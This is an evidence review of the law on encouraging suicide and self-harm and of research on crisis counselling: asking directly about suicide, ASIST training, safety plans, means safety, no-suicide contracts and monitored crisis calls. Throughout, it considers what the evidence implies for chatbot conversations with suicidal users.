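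This law would be extremely broad if it did not require intent. Prosecutions also require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), as set out in the CPS's *Policy for Prosecutors in Respect of Cases of Encouraging or Assisting Suicide* (2010).

Tyler Webb's case shows how the law applies to an online conversation. Webb, who was 22, used the messaging app Telegram to tell a vulnerable woman of the same age that she had nothing to live for. He told her to harm herself, and then to kill herself during a video call while he watched. He pleaded guilty, and the CPS's *Prison term for ‘legal first’ prosecution of man* gives his sentence as nine years and four months, partly to be served in hospital. His conduct resembled Melchert-Dinkel's in many ways, but prosecutors in England didn't need to show that his words had any effect.

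Webb was also the first person charged under section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which made it an offence to encourage or assist serious self-harm by speech, writing or electronic messages. Parliament modelled this on the suicide offence. "Serious" means harm amounting to grievous bodily harm. The issue at the first jury trial was whether the defendant intended to encourage really serious harm, according to *Kwame Sekyere Acts in The UK’s First Trial of Encouraging Self-Harm* by Foundry Chambers, the defence barrister's chambers. Thames Gazette's *First Jury Conviction Under Online Safety Act as Two Men Jailed* reports that the two defendants had coerced girls of 16 and 17 into injuring themselves and then mocked them online. One man was sentenced to four years and the other to two years and nine months.

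Other early cases combined the new offence with sexual crimes. The CPS describes a 42-year-old man who posed as several teenage boys to groom a 13-year-old girl and encouraged her to harm herself. He received a 20-year sentence. According to the CPS, a teenager received four years and nine months after admitting one count of encouraging self-harm and six other offences. Because both sentences also covered other offences, they don't show how seriously judges take the encouragement itself.

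The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will repeal section 184 and replace it with an offence that also covers physical help, such as giving somebody the means to harm themselves, but these provisions were not yet in force in August 2026. *Crackdown on those who assist in self-harm*, a government press release of May 2025, gave the maximum sentence as five years and said that a person could be guilty even if no injury followed. It added that people who share their own experiences of self-harm without intending to encourage it would not commit an offence.

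Some legislators wanted more than that assurance. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would oblige the government to consult self-harm charities, clinicians and lawyers and then issue guidance on the offence, including its intent requirement (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The worry is understandable, because people who harm themselves often talk to one another, and an outsider can mistake a message of solidarity for encouragement.

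Under the 2026 Act, an internet provider does not commit the offence merely by carrying somebody's message. It is less clear how this would apply to a company whose own software wrote the message, though prosecutors would still have to prove intent. Online services have separate duties to deal with illegal content. The government made encouraging serious self-harm a priority offence under the Online Safety Act in December 2025, and Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) combined it with encouraging suicide in a single category of illegal harm.

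### Where encouragement ends and assistance begins

| Case | What the defendant said or did | Mental state required | Did prosecutors have to prove causation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melchert-Dinkel (Drybrough) | Feigned sympathy and a shared plan; gave detailed instructions | Intent to assist | Yes, a direct causal link, though not the only cause | Conviction for assisting upheld, 2015 |
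| Melchert-Dinkel (Kajouji) | Feigned sympathy and a shared plan; gave no detailed instructions | Intent to assist | No, for an attempt; they needed a substantial step towards assisting | Conviction for attempting to assist reversed, 2015 |
| You | Sustained abuse; repeatedly told him to die | Recklessness | Yes, but she pleaded guilty before trial | Suspended jail sentence and probation, 2021 |
| Morant (counselling) | Religious, financial and personal persuasion | Intent to persuade | Yes, "but for" his words | Ten years, 2018 |
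| Morant (aiding) | Helped her obtain equipment | Intent to help, knowing she would or might use it | No need to show she would have lived without the help | Six years, served concurrently, 2018 |
| Webb | Told a woman to harm and kill herself | Intent to encourage | No | Nine years and four months, partly in hospital |
| First jury trial under section 184 | Coerced two girls into injuring themselves | Intent to encourage serious harm | No | Four years; two years and nine months |

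Lawmakers don't agree on whether encouragement is less serious than assistance. In Minnesota only assistance is a crime. New South Wales punishes encouragement less severely, with a maximum of five years for inciting or counselling a suicide or attempt and ten for aiding one, according to Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia. England covers both with one offence and one maximum sentence. Queensland also sets the same maximum for both, but Morant received a longer sentence for persuading his wife to kill herself than for helping her do it.

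State laws in the US also vary. In 1997 the US Supreme Court upheld a Washington State law that banned knowingly causing or aiding a suicide attempt. The challengers had claimed a right to assistance in dying, so the ruling didn't settle how far a state may punish speech. Massachusetts relies on manslaughter law instead.

Both approaches have reasonable arguments for them. Practical help is easier to identify than encouragement, and a law confined to it is less likely to catch a friend who says something clumsy or a person who believes in a right to die. But someone who persuades a wavering person to die, as Drybrough and Roy both were, may have done more to cause the death than someone who helps a person already determined to die. Davis's distinction reflects this difference better than Minnesota's, but it requires a jury to work out when and why another person formed an intention.

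The courts agree that some speech to suicidal people can be a crime. Telling a vulnerable person to die, with the intention that they should, is a crime in England, and in Queensland if it induces the death. In Massachusetts it can be manslaughter if it overpowers the person's will. Giving a suicidal person detailed instructions, with the intention of helping them die, is a crime even in Minnesota, where the law gives speech the most protection. These are fairly firm grounds for saying that no person or chatbot should do either, but speech that falls short of these crimes isn't necessarily safe. The Minnesota court struck down the ban on encouragement because it covered too much speech, yet the court had no doubt about the "depravity" of Melchert-Dinkel's conduct.

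### Few cases, chosen after the event

Very few cases reach a verdict. The CPS recorded 209 cases as assisted suicide in England and Wales from 2009 to the end of March 2026, according to its page *Assisted Suicide*. Six ended in successful prosecutions and two in acquittals. These figures cover a wide range of conduct, and the police presumably never learn of many conversations in which one person encourages another to die.

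The cases that reach court are unusual. Webb wanted to watch a woman die, and Morant stood to gain a large sum of money. Prosecutors also need evidence, so they are more likely to bring cases with a long trail of messages or a confession. A tired relative who once said "maybe you'd be better off" is unlikely to be prosecuted, whatever effect the remark had.

In most of these cases, the court also started with a death and looked back at what had led to it. If 1,000 suicidal people had received the same messages as Drybrough and one had died, a court would see only that person's conversation. The records of that case would look the same if 500 had died. Melchert-Dinkel also found both of his victims on suicide websites, where people are already at higher risk. Some people on those sites would have died without hearing from him, and a trial can't establish how many.

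The English offences avoid part of this problem because prosecutors can act when nobody has died. But prosecutors still hear mainly about extreme conduct, and they don't have to prove that the words had any effect, so their cases provide even less evidence about how such words affect people.

Case law is least useful for judging milder replies from a well-meaning listener, such as agreeing that a situation is hopeless, or offering sympathy without asking about suicide. No court in these cases had to decide whether such replies make a death more likely. Estimating their effect requires data from many conversations, including those after which the person lived, and a comparison with people who received different replies.

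## Controlled studies of asking directly, counsellor training and safety plans

Many professionals avoid asking about suicide because they fear the question could plant the idea. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary-care physicians, 23% of whom would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients for this reason. In a similar survey of 103 general practitioners in England, a third believed that questions about suicidal behaviour could induce thoughts of self-harm. The 988 Lifeline, by contrast, requires its counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation.

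Researchers can run experiments on asking people directly about suicide, which they could not do with messages like Carter's. They choose at random whom to ask, so that the two groups are similar in other respects, and then check whether the people they asked have more suicidal thoughts afterwards than the people they didn't ask.

### The school experiment

Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) did this with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*. *When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe*, which uses data from the same screening programme, reports that the schools were in suburban counties and that parents received a letter beforehand and could withdraw their children.

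The researchers randomised whole classes. In one set of classes, 1,172 students completed a mental health survey that included questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. The other 1,170 students completed the same survey without those questions. Two days later, both groups completed a second survey that asked about suicidal thoughts, including any since the first survey.

| Measure | Asked in the first survey | Not asked | P value |
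|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distress score at the end of the first survey | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.66 |
| Mean distress score two days later | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.41 |
| Depressive feelings | 13.3% | 11.0% | 0.19 |
| Suicidal thoughts since the first survey | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.49 |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the questions made no difference, so none of these gaps is good evidence of harm. A difference of 0.4 is tiny on the distress scale, which runs from −12 to 60. The groups also had almost the same mean score on a separate suicidal ideation questionnaire, 6.5 and 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 90, according to Psychiatric News.

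The study was too small to rule out a slight effect. Treating each student as an independent observation gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) for suicidal thoughts from about 0.8 percentage points lower to 2.4 points higher among the students who were asked. The proper interval is probably wider because classmates tend to resemble one another. A large harmful effect is therefore very unlikely, but the questions could still have prompted suicidal thoughts in one or two students per hundred.

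People who talk to a chatbot about suicide are more like the students who were already struggling than the rest. Among the 544 students with elevated depressive symptoms, 18.9% of those asked about suicide reported suicidal ideation, compared with 23.8% of those not asked. If the 544 were split about evenly between the groups, chance could easily produce that gap. Two other results were statistically significant. When the first survey had asked about suicide, depressed students were less distressed (P = 0.01) and students who had previously attempted suicide were less suicidal (P = 0.02). Gould suggested that being asked may have been a relief.

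That is plausible, but the researchers looked at several subgroups and outcomes, so a few favourable results could have turned up by chance. I am more confident that the questions didn't harm these students than that they helped them.

### What the reviews found

Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, none of which reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation after people were asked about it. They also suggested that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts. The evidence for that is weaker, because many of the 13 papers didn't compare people who were asked with people who weren't.

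In one study, researchers screened adolescents every six months after psychiatric inpatient care, and those who began with the most severe suicidal thoughts improved the most. But people who enter a study at their worst tend to improve anyway. Another study, *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* (Aseltine, James and colleagues, 2007), was a randomised trial of a school programme with 4,133 students. Those in the programme reported fewer suicide attempts about three months later. The programme also improved students' knowledge of depression and their attitudes to it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of asking alone. Dazzi and colleagues also describe the school experiment as if asking had reduced distress among students generally, but it did so only among depressed students.

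Two of the smaller studies in their review show how much individuals can differ. Every four months for two years, one team assessed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts. Suicidality rose during 16.4% of the 764 sessions and fell during 17.5%, and 44 of the women had at least one session in which it rose. The other team interviewed 63 people with a history of self-harm or suicidality about their experiences. Their emotional state improved in 57% of cases and worsened in 22%, where the main reasons were that the interview had reminded them of their difficulties or made them feel ashamed. Neither study had a comparison group that wasn't asked, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Still, some people may feel worse even when the average effect is near zero, so a chatbot that asks about suicide should notice how the person reacts.

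Later reviewers pooled the results statistically. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, combined 13 articles and found no significant harm. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 18 studies and found small benefits:

- Suicidal ideation fell slightly (g = −0.13, P < 0.001). This is about an eighth of a standard deviation, enough to move somebody from the middle of a group to roughly the 45th percentile. Adolescents' ideation fell nearly twice as much as adults'.
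- The odds of suicidal behaviour were lower (odds ratio 0.714, P < 0.05). If 10 in 100 people would otherwise have engaged in suicidal behaviour, this odds ratio implies about 7 in 100.

Those P values mean that both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero effect, though the interval for behaviour may only narrowly exclude it. The bigger problem is that Blades and colleagues included exposure to any suicide-related content, and they describe the fall in ideation as a change from before the exposure to after it. Some of that fall could be ordinary improvement over time.

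Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues (2022), in *What's the harm in asking?*, reviewed 17 studies but pooled only the eight that compared people who were asked with people who weren't, which is the right comparison for this question. They found no statistically significant harmful or beneficial effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, and called for more randomised trials with a low risk of bias before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

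These four reviews searched for studies of much the same question in overlapping years, so they are not independent confirmations. But the evidence doesn't come only from American teenagers. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide* reports a randomised trial in London general practices among patients with signs of depression. Asking them about suicidal ideation did not appear to make them feel that life was not worth living.

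### Younger children and repeated questions

Children aged 8 to 12 might be more suggestible than teenagers. The National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study by Hennefield and colleagues (2026), who followed 192 children of this age in Missouri for a year. The 68 with no history of suicidal thoughts answered a short online questionnaire every month, and the 124 with a history answered it every week. The children reported whether, in the past week, they had wished to be dead, felt that others would be better off if they were dead, or thought of killing themselves. The researchers added a question about current intent.

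A "yes" appeared in 1.6% of the lower-risk group's questionnaires and 7% of the higher-risk group's. In the higher-risk group, the odds of a "yes" barely changed with each successive questionnaire (odds ratio 0.99, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.00). In the lower-risk group they rose slightly (1.04, 1.00 to 1.09), but the rise was not quite statistically significant. An increase of 4% per questionnaire would raise the odds by about 60% over twelve questionnaires, though from a very low starting point.

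The researchers also checked whether answering the questionnaire one month made a "yes" more likely the next. The interval for the lower-risk children, 0.07 to 2.19, is too wide to show whether it did. Every child in the study answered the questions, so the study can't show how similar children would have fared without them. Many had also taken part in earlier research on depression in early childhood, so the subject was probably not new to them. Hennefield and colleagues wrote that they "want to be careful about claiming no risk".

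### Can a chatbot rely on these studies?

There seems to be no published trial in which a chatbot asked some people about suicide but not others. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* reports that university students in a 2026 trial had lower anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than with face-to-face group therapy. The trial is evidence about whether chatbots can help distressed people, but not about the effect of asking them about suicide.

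Participants in the studies answered a person or a questionnaire, mostly in research settings. For example, in *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, Harris and Goh randomly assigned 259 people to complete either a suicide scale with intensive questions about death or a quality-of-life scale, and measured their mood immediately before and after. A chatbot's question comes mid-conversation, sometimes after hours of talk about something painful, and the user may wonder who will see the answer.

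On the other hand, a questionnaire on a screen is fairly similar to a typed question, and the children in Missouri answered theirs online. The fear of planting the idea also makes little sense when the user has already said that they want to die. It applies mainly to users who seem distressed but haven't mentioned suicide, and the school experiment tested a similar situation by asking people who hadn't raised the subject. The evidence that asking is safe probably applies reasonably well to a chatbot that asks once, in plain words, but less well to one that repeats the question every few messages, which nobody in these studies did.

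There is much less evidence that asking helps. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of systematic reviews, found that both the benefits and the harms of screening young people for suicide risk were unknown. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because a screening programme can fail to prevent any attempts without making students more suicidal.

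Asking someone directly about suicide is useful mainly because of what the listener learns. Whether this helps the person depends on how the listener responds.

### Training counsellors in ASIST

Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) is a two-day workshop on how to talk with a suicidal person. Gould and colleagues (2013) tested it in a randomised trial on the national crisis line that later became 988. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) reviewed 33 studies in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* and called this trial the most robust evidence about what happens during a crisis call. They found only one other randomised trial, which involved the families and friends of suicidal men and had serious flaws.

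Seventeen crisis centres each sent two staff members on a five-day course to learn to teach ASIST, who then trained the counsellors at their own centre. All the centres eventually got the training, but the researchers randomly assigned them to three start dates so that centres still waiting could serve as a comparison.

Between June 2008 and December 2009, trained raters listened in on 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people. This is *silent monitoring*: the raters took no part in the call. They didn't know which centre they were listening to or whether the counsellor had taken ASIST. They rated what the counsellor did and how the caller sounded. Callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counsellors were more likely to improve by the end of the call:

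| Caller by the end of the call | Odds ratio, ASIST compared with no ASIST | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Less suicidal | 1.74 | 1.39 to 2.18 |
| Less overwhelmed | 1.46 | 1.18 to 1.82 |
| More hopeful | 1.35 | 1.04 to 1.77 |
| Less depressed | 1.31 | 1.01 to 1.71 |

If, for example, 40% of callers became less suicidal when they spoke to a counsellor without ASIST training, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that to about 54% for callers who spoke to a trained one. The effects on hope and depression were smaller, and their intervals come close to 1, the value that means no effect.

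When a caller hinted at suicide, the trained counsellors more often connected the hint to suicidal thoughts. They also more often explored the caller's reasons for living (odds ratio 1.46, 95% interval 1.03 to 2.07) and ambivalence about dying, and more often discussed which friends or relatives could help. They kept callers on the phone longer, according to SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014).

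But they were no more likely than other counsellors to ask about suicide plans, preparations, intent or previous attempts. The raters also didn't find them more empathic, better at building rapport or more effective overall. This is a little surprising, since one might expect such training to work by improving empathy and making assessment more thorough.

One explanation is that talking about ambivalence and reasons for living helps callers who are undecided. Another is that longer calls help, whatever the counsellor talks about. A third, less encouraging explanation is that a caller who has just been talking about their children may sound less suicidal to a rater without feeling much different. The trial randomised the training as a package, so it can't separate these explanations.

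It also does not show that risk assessment is useless. Counsellors in both groups skipped it too often, and the researchers stressed that they should do more of it. The teaching may have been part of the problem, since counsellors whose trainers taught the relevant segment more skilfully asked more often about current plans and earlier suicidal thoughts. How closely trainers followed the manual made little difference. Syfrah lists a registered trial that will test whether AI feedback on risk assessments helps the crisis-line staff who carry them out.

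Hoffberg and colleagues rated the ASIST trial at moderate risk of bias, which is lower than in most studies in the field. Its main limitation is that it measured outcomes only until the end of the call, not whether callers later attempted suicide.

Training can also improve counsellors' listening. In *Competency-Based Training and Assessment of Listening Skills*, researchers randomised 71 trainee counsellors in Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands to take a course or wait for it. Each then handled a simulated emergency call with an actor, and the trained group listened significantly better. No real callers took part, so the trial shows that people can learn the skill but not how much it helps callers. Scripted tests of chatbots have the same limitation.

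Almost everything the ASIST counsellors did differently was verbal, and a model could do the same in text. It could ask what has kept somebody going, or respond to "I don't know if I want to die" by exploring the uncertainty. We can only guess whether this would have the same effect. Hoffberg and colleagues found three studies of crisis chat and none of crisis texting. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training* counted only two earlier tests of whether chat helplines work, both with some positive results. All those callers and chatters were talking to a human being, which may be part of what helped.

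### Safety plans and follow-up calls

A safety plan gives the person something to use after the conversation ends. Stanley and colleagues (2018) found that suicidal emergency department patients who made a plan and received follow-up phone calls had less suicidal behaviour and engaged more with treatment than patients who received usual care (HCPLive, *Safety planning intervention linked to reduced suicidal behavior, improved treatment engagement*).

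Stanley and colleagues compared existing groups rather than assigning patients at random, so differences between the patients, or between the places that treated them, could account for some of the result. The study also can't show whether the plan or the calls mattered more.

The same problem affects a clinical trial with nearly 1,400 suicidal patients at eight hospitals (Brown University, 2017). Patients received extra screening, guidance on safety planning and regular phone check-ins. Their relative risk of attempting suicide was 20% lower than under standard care, and they made 30% fewer attempts in total. The second figure can be larger because some people attempt suicide more than once.

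*Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (2021) pooled six studies with 3,536 participants. Patients who made a plan had 0.57 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those in the comparison groups (95% interval 0.408 to 0.795). For every 16 people who received the intervention, one fewer engaged in suicidal behaviour. These figures imply rates of roughly 8 in 100 with a plan and 14 or 15 in 100 without one.

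The pooled studies showed no significant effect on suicidal ideation. People with a safety plan seem to have had the same thoughts but acted on them less often. This is plausible because the plan sets out what to do when the thoughts return. If so, a chatbot conversation could help somebody who leaves it feeling just as suicidal as before, and a test that measured only their mood at the end would miss the benefit.

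The results for young people are less encouraging. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found five studies of safety planning used on its own. Safety planning was not associated with reductions in suicidal ideation, suicidal behaviour, attempts or return visits to hospital. The studies had a moderate to high risk of bias, and five studies can easily miss a real effect. Even so, the adult results may not apply to young people, and the plan may not work as well without the calls and other care that often came with it.

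Two studies may provide better evidence on safety planning. One is a registered trial that randomly assigns patients in acute care either to make a safety plan or to receive information about risk factors and warning signs. According to its description on Veeva, clinicians are adopting safety planning widely although no randomised trial has settled whether it works. FindATrial's *Safety Planning Intervention rollout in Swedish psychiatric services to prevent suicide* describes a larger study, expected to include about 8,000 adults, that will measure suicide-related emergency visits and hospital stays after a single planning session.

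Evidence on safety planning at crisis lines is lacking, according to Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025) in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, and even a clear result in hospitals would not fill that gap. They surveyed 97 staff and interviewed 28 of them. Most liked safety planning, with average ratings of at least 4.3 out of 5, but they described practical problems. Some callers had already tried everything and rejected each suggestion. Others needed housing or work, which no plan could supply. One counsellor said a whole call could be spent overcoming the barriers to a single part of the plan.

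A chatbot has some of the same difficulties, since its contact with people is also brief and remote. It has the small advantage that the plan is already in writing, whereas the Missouri counsellors didn't always get callers to write theirs down. But a chatbot that waits for the user to come back can't replace a follow-up call, which may be much of the reason adults in the hospital studies did better.

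Software other than chatbots has had some success. HealthDay's *Phone app reduces suicide among high risk patients* (2025) describes a clinical trial of a suicide-prevention app. However, the app's developer funded the trial, and the researchers wanted larger studies with longer follow-up.

### Brief contact after an attempt

After a suicide attempt, some services contact people by phone or letter, with or without a safety plan. Dazzi and colleagues describe a trial that followed 605 people discharged from emergency departments. Those who received a phone call after a month were less likely to attempt suicide again over 13 months than those who received no call (P = 0.03).

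A team led from the University of Zurich reviewed 36 randomised trials of brief interventions and contact after a suicide attempt, with about 9,500 adults, and found significantly fewer repeat attempts. The 33 trials they pooled tested safety plans and short courses of psychotherapy as well as phone calls and letters, so the overall result doesn't show the effect of a call or letter alone. All the participants had sought treatment after an attempt, as the National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts* notes.

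These trials provide stronger evidence than we have for most of what happens inside a crisis call, because they were randomised and counted suicide attempts. But their setting was less like a chatbot conversation than a crisis call is, because the participants were patients known to a health service, and the service contacted them. Many chatbot users have never attempted suicide, and a message from a machine may not convey that somebody remembered them.

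### Means safety

*Means safety* is putting time and distance between a person at risk and whatever they might use. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends counselling on means safety as part of the minimum care for patients with suicidal ideation, along with a referral, crisis numbers and a safety plan, according to The Hospitalist's *Supporting Suicidal Patients After Discharge from the Emergency Department*. Means safety has a strong rationale for people who act within minutes of deciding to, because a delay gives the crisis time to pass.

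Means safety is one step of a standard safety plan. Studies of safety planning tested the whole plan, so they don't show how much this step contributed to the fall in suicidal behaviour. A recommendation from an accrediting body doesn't show this either, because it isn't a trial.

Raising the subject can backfire in a remote conversation. A Missouri counsellor told Shields and colleagues that callers sometimes respond by insisting they are fine, and that the word "emergency" makes many of them think of hospital. Callers who fear the police or involuntary treatment may then have a reason to end the conversation. A model would have to present means safety as something the user can do with a person they trust, which it can do without discussing methods. It is unknown whether users would act on the suggestion.

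### No-suicide contracts

In a no-suicide contract, a patient promises a clinician, aloud or in writing, not to act on suicidal thoughts and to seek help in a crisis. Clinicians once used these contracts widely, but *Safety Planning*, a review of care on the day of discharge from psychiatric hospital, found no evidence that they reduce suicidal behaviour.

The contracts may also do harm. A patient who feels pressured into a promise may trust the clinician less, or may later hide suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician, who would then feel more reassured while knowing less about the danger. Barbara Stanley, who studied safety planning, told HCPLive that only the patient gives anything in such a contract, and that patients say it mostly makes the clinician or institution feel better.

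The evidence that contracts for safety cause harm comes mainly from clinical reasoning and patients' accounts. There is firmer evidence that an alternative works better. In a 2017 study led by the psychologist Craig Bryan, crisis response planning, which resembles safety planning, was much more effective than a contract at reducing suicide attempts.

A chatbot that writes "promise me you won't do anything tonight" is asking for a no-suicide contract, even if the wording is kind. The user can type "I promise" and close the chat, but that reply gives the model almost no information. Asking what the user will do if the thoughts get worse at two in the morning, and who they could wake up, takes a few more messages but gives them the start of a plan.

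## What monitored calls and caller interviews show about helpful counselling

Crisis lines can't turn suicidal callers away to create a comparison group, so most research on them is observational. Researchers listen to calls, read chats or interview callers afterwards, and compare the conversations that went well with those that went badly. They have studied many thousands of conversations this way, often in more detail than the controlled trials allow. But a caller who is already calming down is easier to counsel well, so good counselling and good outcomes can go together even if the counselling didn't cause the outcome.

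### Listening in on calls

In silent monitoring, which the ASIST trial also used, raters listen to calls and fill in a form about what the counsellor does and how the caller seems. RAND, an American research organisation, simplified two forms that Madelyn Gould of Columbia University had used, partly so that crisis centres could monitor their own calls. Silent monitoring doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but raters have to judge the caller's state by ear and usually don't learn what happens after the call.

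In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers* (1997), Mishara and Daigle studied 617 calls from suicidal people to two centres and sorted what the 110 volunteers said into 20 categories. Callers became less depressed on 14% of the calls and less urgently suicidal on 27%. The volunteer and caller agreed on a "contract" in 68% of the calls, and follow-up data suggested that callers kept a little over half of these contracts. The 14% and 27% figures are far lower than the share of callers who say in interviews that a call helped them, which is a reason to be careful with both kinds of measure.

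A larger project monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in an American network. According to *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), the centres varied greatly in what counsellors did and how well they did it, and counsellors did not systematically assess suicide risk. The 988 Lifeline now requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, which addresses this failing.

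Mishara and his colleagues also compared counsellors' behaviour with callers' outcomes on 1,431 of the crisis calls. Empathy and respect, a supportive approach with good contact, and collaborative problem-solving were associated with better outcomes. In collaborative problem-solving, the counsellor and caller work out together what the caller could do. Active listening, in which the counsellor mainly reflects the caller's words and feelings back to them, was not associated with better outcomes.

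Listening may still help callers despite this result. If nearly all counsellors listened actively, the researchers would have had few calls without active listening for comparison, and empathy, which did matter, is hard to show without listening. But the result suggests that technique alone is not enough. Chatbots paraphrase fluently, but a reply that only tells the user "it sounds like you feel trapped" offers no more than active listening in this narrow sense.

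Raters monitored 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines for *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*. Counsellors at some centres asked about current risk and past attempts much more consistently than those at others, which matters because callers don't choose who answers. Callers' distress was more likely to ease if the centre belonged to the national Lifeline network, though Lifeline centres may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

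Callers generally seem better at the end of a call than at the start. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible services for suicidal adults. Studies of phone and text services, including a Taiwanese study of 63,696 callers, consistently reported less suicidal ideation and distress afterwards. The exception was a moderated Dutch forum where users talked to one another. Of the users surveyed, 35% felt better after visiting and 12% felt worse.

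A fall in a caller's distress during a call is weak evidence that the call caused it, because people tend to ring at a bad moment and some would have felt calmer anyway. Spahn and colleagues ask for randomised trials where feasible, and for research on longer-term outcomes.

### What callers report later

For *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), Gould's team collected assessments of 1,085 suicidal people during their calls to eight American centres and reached 380 of them again within about three weeks. Callers became less suicidal during the call. Afterwards, their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease, but their intent to die did not fall further, and 43.2% of those reached again had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

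Callers' intent to die, measured at the end of the call, was the best predictor of later suicidality, so a counsellor who asks about intent only at the beginning misses the more informative answer. The same could be true of a chatbot. However, almost two-thirds of the callers did not take part in the follow-up, and they might have shown a different pattern.

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, asked callers what they thought the call had achieved. They interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called one of 12 centres between April 2020 and August 2021. The interviews took place 13 days after the call on average. More than half of the callers had attempted suicide at some point before it, and about 42% had wanted to die more than they wanted to live. Their answers were very favourable:

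- 97.7% said the call had helped them, 71.7% of them "a lot" and 26.0% "a little".
- 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, 69.6% "a lot" and 18.5% "a little".
- 40.8% had had thoughts of killing themselves since the call.

The calls may have helped despite the last figure. As with safety plans, a person may have the same thoughts and still be better able to live through them.

The second figure also doesn't mean that 88% of the callers would otherwise have died. In the same interviews, 111 people said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called. Yet only 44 said the question of whether the call had stopped them didn't apply, and seven said it had not stopped them at all. So dozens must have credited the call with preventing something they also said was very unlikely. They may have meant that it helped them out of a frightening state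 of mind, which is valuable but not the same as preventing a suicide.

### Connection, problem-solving and safety work

The interviewers also asked callers to rate their counsellor in three areas. Connection covered listening, empathy and making the caller feel welcome. Problem-solving covered working with the caller on their situation, treating them as a partner and empowering them. Safety work covered exploring suicidal thoughts, understanding the risk, finding ways to stay safe and connecting the caller with reasons for living. They then asked about plans and referrals.

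| What the caller reported | Odds ratio for suicidal thoughts since the call | Odds ratio for "stopped me a lot" rather than "a little" | Odds ratio for "helped a lot" rather than "a little" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, per point | 0.76 (0.64 to 0.91) | 1.64 (1.32 to 2.03) | 2.09 (1.68 to 2.53) |
| Problem-solving, per point | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.95) | 1.48 (1.30 to 1.68) | 1.73 (1.52 to 1.98) |
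| Safety work, per point | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.95) | 1.45 (1.29 to 1.63) | 1.55 (1.38 to 1.73) |
| A plan for staying safe after the call | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.52) | 1.73 (0.89 to 3.33) | 1.99 (1.11 to 3.56) |
| A plan for a future crisis | 0.86 (0.54 to 1.36) | 1.79 (1.02 to 3.14) | 2.28 (1.37 to 3.79) |
| A mental health referral | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.35) | 1.08 (0.65 to 1.79) | 1.07 (0.67 to 1.70) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. If 50 out of 100 callers who gave a particular connection score later had suicidal thoughts, their odds would be 50 to 50, or 1. Callers who scored their counsellor one point higher would have odds of 0.76, meaning about 43 out of 100 would have suicidal thoughts later.

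Connection does not necessarily matter more than problem-solving or safety work, even though its odds ratio is further from 1 (0.76 against 0.87). Each ratio is for a one-level increase, and the scales have different numbers of levels. Very few callers gave low ratings, so the researchers merged the lowest scores, which left four levels on the connection scale and eight on each of the others. If the chance of the outcome were 50 in 100 at the bottom of each scale, the odds ratios imply it would be about 31 in 100 at the top for connection and about 27 in 100 for problem-solving or safety work. The three are also hard to separate, because callers who rated a counsellor highly in one area tended to do so in the others.

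The bigger difficulty is that callers rated the counsellor and reported how they had been doing in the same interview. Callers who had a good fortnight may therefore remember the counsellor as kinder and more attentive. Gould and colleagues accept that people are likely to praise a counsellor if they found the call helpful, but they think it more notable that good ratings also went with fewer suicidal thoughts later. That is a fair point, since reporting such thoughts is less obviously a judgement of the call, but people who had recovered may still have remembered the counsellor more favourably.

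The sample probably also leaned towards satisfied callers. Counsellors asked callers for permission to pass on their details only after the crisis work was over, so anyone who hung up angrily had little chance of taking part. They also didn't ask callers who needed emergency services, so the study leaves out many of the people in the greatest danger and almost everyone with a reason to resent an unwanted visit from the police. Of the 1,169 people asked, 900 agreed. The researchers selected 642 of them, 22 were ineligible, and 437 completed an interview.

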